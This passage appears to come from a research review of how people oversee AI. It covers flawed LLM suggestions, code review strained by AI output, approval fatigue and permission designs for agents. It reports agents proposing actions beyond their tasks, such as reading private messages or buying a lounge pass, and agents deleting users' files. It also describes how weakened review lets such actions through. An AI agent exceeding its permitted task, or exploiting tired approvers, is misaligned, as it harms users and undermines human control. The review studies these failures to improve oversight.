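When people had ten minutes to write an essay, those who had to start alone and got the chatbot late did significantly worse than those who had it from the start. With 30 minutes, those who got it late did better, but no two groups differed significantly. The effect of when people got the chatbot depended significantly on how long they had, so writing first seems to be a poor idea under a tight deadline. The evidence that it improves an essay when there is plenty of time is weak, and people who wrote first scored no higher than people who never had the chatbot.

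One clearer benefit of writing first was that, given 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot late wrote less one-sided essays than people without it, and made about as many arguments. People who had the chatbot throughout later remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

They also left much of the chatbot's help unused. In the 30-minute sessions, it gave them an average of 6.73 valid arguments, but their essays contained only 4.42. The researchers never saw the chatbot misrepresent a document when they tested it, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether writing first helps people catch false claims.

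### Giving a reason for each decision

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, did plant errors. University students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and got eight suggestions from the language model GPT-4.1 for improving it. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed; the errors included a made-up theory with fictitious references and an irrelevant data source. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

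| | Decision only (65 students) | Decision and reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Writing reasons made students much less likely to accept flawed suggestions and did not significantly change how often they accepted sound ones. If accepting a sound suggestion and rejecting a flawed one both count as correct, students were right 58% of the time without writing reasons and about 73% of the time with them. They would have been right 50% of the time if they had accepted every suggestion. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, by contrast, forcing seems to have lost almost as many correct answers as it gained.

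Real writing tools presumably give better advice than this. If 90% of the suggestions were sound and students behaved the same way, they would score 76% without reasons and 83% with them, still below the 90% they would get by accepting everything. That comparison is a little unfair to the students, because a writer can have a good reason to decline a sound suggestion.

The reasons students gave were often shallow. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for rejecting every flawed one. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time spent deciding rose from two minutes to almost five. The extra time may be acceptable in a single class exercise, but it is unknown whether students would still think about their reasons after a term of writing them.

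Splitting up the decisions had little effect by itself. A third group could accept all the suggestions with one click, and 32% did, about the same as the 31% who accepted all eight one at a time.

The evidence for other writing tools is much thinner. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, found that people's writing resembled an AI's suggestions more closely when they had seen the suggestions. None of the suggestions in this main experiment was wrong, so resembling them wasn't necessarily a fault. Welzel and Vincent then built an interface that shows writers this similarity as they work, but tried it with only four students.

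*It makes you think* (2025) describes a tool that puts critiques and alternatives beside an AI's shortlist. In a study of 24 people, a qualitative analysis found that the critiques prompted critical thinking, but the study did not measure the size of the effect.

### When code arrives faster than people can review it

Software companies already have a procedure for checking long, complicated work. A programmer submits a change, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the shared program. If the change causes trouble, someone can undo it.

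He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened to this procedure at a company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. Their data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
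| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved without comment about twice as many as before.

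He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes. These figures are some evidence against a sudden collapse in code quality, but much weaker evidence about the quality of review. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious defect, and careful reviewers reject 30 of them. If tired reviewers reject only 10, the number of defective changes that get through doubles from 20 to 40, but the merge rate rises by just two percentage points.

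People only revert a change after they notice a problem, so the revert rate misses undiscovered security holes and code that works but will be hard to modify later. An approval without comments is ambiguous, since the reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong. The company could measure review quality directly by planting known defects in a test copy of the program, or by having experts review a sample of approved changes again.

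The results come from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, where developers chose when to start using the tools. Both the gain in output and the strain on reviewers could be smaller elsewhere.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents adds to people's workload and also makes them worse at supervising. Someone has to supervise agents while they work, because agents can do harmful or irreversible things and no test before release can cover every sequence of actions. But the supervisor faces a fast stream of plans, commands and requests for permission. After approving many requests, people stop reading them closely, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". They also get less practice because the agent does the work, so they become less able to recognise a mistake.

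User approval may also create a feedback loop, because developers often treat it as a sign that the AI did well and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could produce agents whose plans sound more confident and are easier to skim, making the agents even harder to oversee.

This is a position paper with no new experiment, and the evidence for its steps varies in strength. Plenty of research shows that people miss errors when they monitor automation. Lasting loss of skill is less certain because the colonoscopy studies conflict. The feedback loop is a plausible risk, but nobody seems to have measured it in a deployed agent.

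Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, when they learned which results to trust. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan unfolds. They also cite users' reports of fading attention and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, and they argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.

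The first point is good, but the second shows only that people currently find the work hard. Brain activity during essay writing is also a poor measure of how well someone supervises an agent. The third is plausible, since what people learn about one version of an AI can be wrong for the next.

Data on code review give the reply some support. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent-written changes merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written changes. Projects that skipped some reviews skipped them for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes, which suggests they were saving attention for riskier code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments than human-written ones, although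 all five agents' changes were merged faster on average.

People do seem to adapt, but other data suggest that some adapt by reviewing less. In 224 organisations examined for *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people typically reviewed changes with traceable AI use less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Reviewers also commented less on both kinds of change. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with traceable AI use and to 46% for other changes.

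### Approving every action or only the risky ones

If people tire of approving everything, an agent could ask only about actions that matter, such as spending money or deleting files. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day. It proposed 11 actions that were necessary for its tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

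| | Approve every action | Approve what an AI flags | Set own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unnecessary actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Even people who saw every action let about 40% of the unnecessary ones through. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since 30 of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 also let it read private messages.

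The AI filter cut requests by almost half and was only slightly worse at blocking unnecessary actions. Yan didn't formally test that difference, which could easily be chance in groups this small. People who set their own rules did worst. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Yan assigned some of the people in this group later and not at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

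The filter alone would have done slightly better than the people using it. It flagged all seven unnecessary actions and three necessary ones, so blocking everything it flagged would have been right for 15 of the 18 actions, or 83%. People with the filter were right about 80% of the time, and people who reviewed every action were right about 81% of the time.

Whether selective review is safer in general depends on how many harmful actions the filter misses. Let *e* be the share of harmful actions people stop when they review everything, *c* the share they stop among flagged actions, and *f* the share of harmful actions the filter flags. Reviewing only the flagged actions stops more harm if

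*f* × *c* > *e*.

The filter in the experiment flagged everything it should have, so *f* was 100%. A different classifier that Yan built missed 14% of the tools in a category it had to block, such as tools that delete things, though the test deliberately included ambiguous tools. With *f* at 86% and *c* at 54%, selective review would stop 46% of harmful actions, fewer than the 60% people stopped when they reviewed everything.

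Selective review would still do better if fatigue pushed that 60% below 46%, but eighteen requests in a few minutes are too few to show whether this would happen. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, proposes that people review less closely as requests pile up in a session, but leaves this hypothesis for others to test.

People who get too many approval requests may turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the agent's requests didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a program called "setup" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code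 the program contains. All the reports describe problems, so they can't show how often approval works. But they suggest that the realistic choice may be between reviewing a few actions and reviewing none.

### Reviewing the plan first

Users can also approve the agent's plan before it starts and then its finished work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that Devin, a coding agent, already has both checkpoints, but it doesn't measure how well such designs work. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research by He, Demartini and Gadiraju in which the design of multi-step agent tasks affected how much people relied on the AI, but a change in reliance doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more of the agent's errors.

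A plan is quick to read and can show that the agent has misunderstood the goal, but not the mistakes it will make while carrying the plan out. For example, someone who approves a plan to "tidy the downloads folder" could still lose the only copy of a contract. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, so approving a plan may make people less watchful afterwards.

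The check at the end helps only if such a mistake can still be undone. *From Delegation to Action Approval* therefore proposes that agents save checkpoints, so that developers can reverse unwanted changes instead of having to catch every problem in advance. A checkpoint would restore the deleted contract, but it couldn't recall an email sent to the wrong client, so the agent needs approval before sending email.
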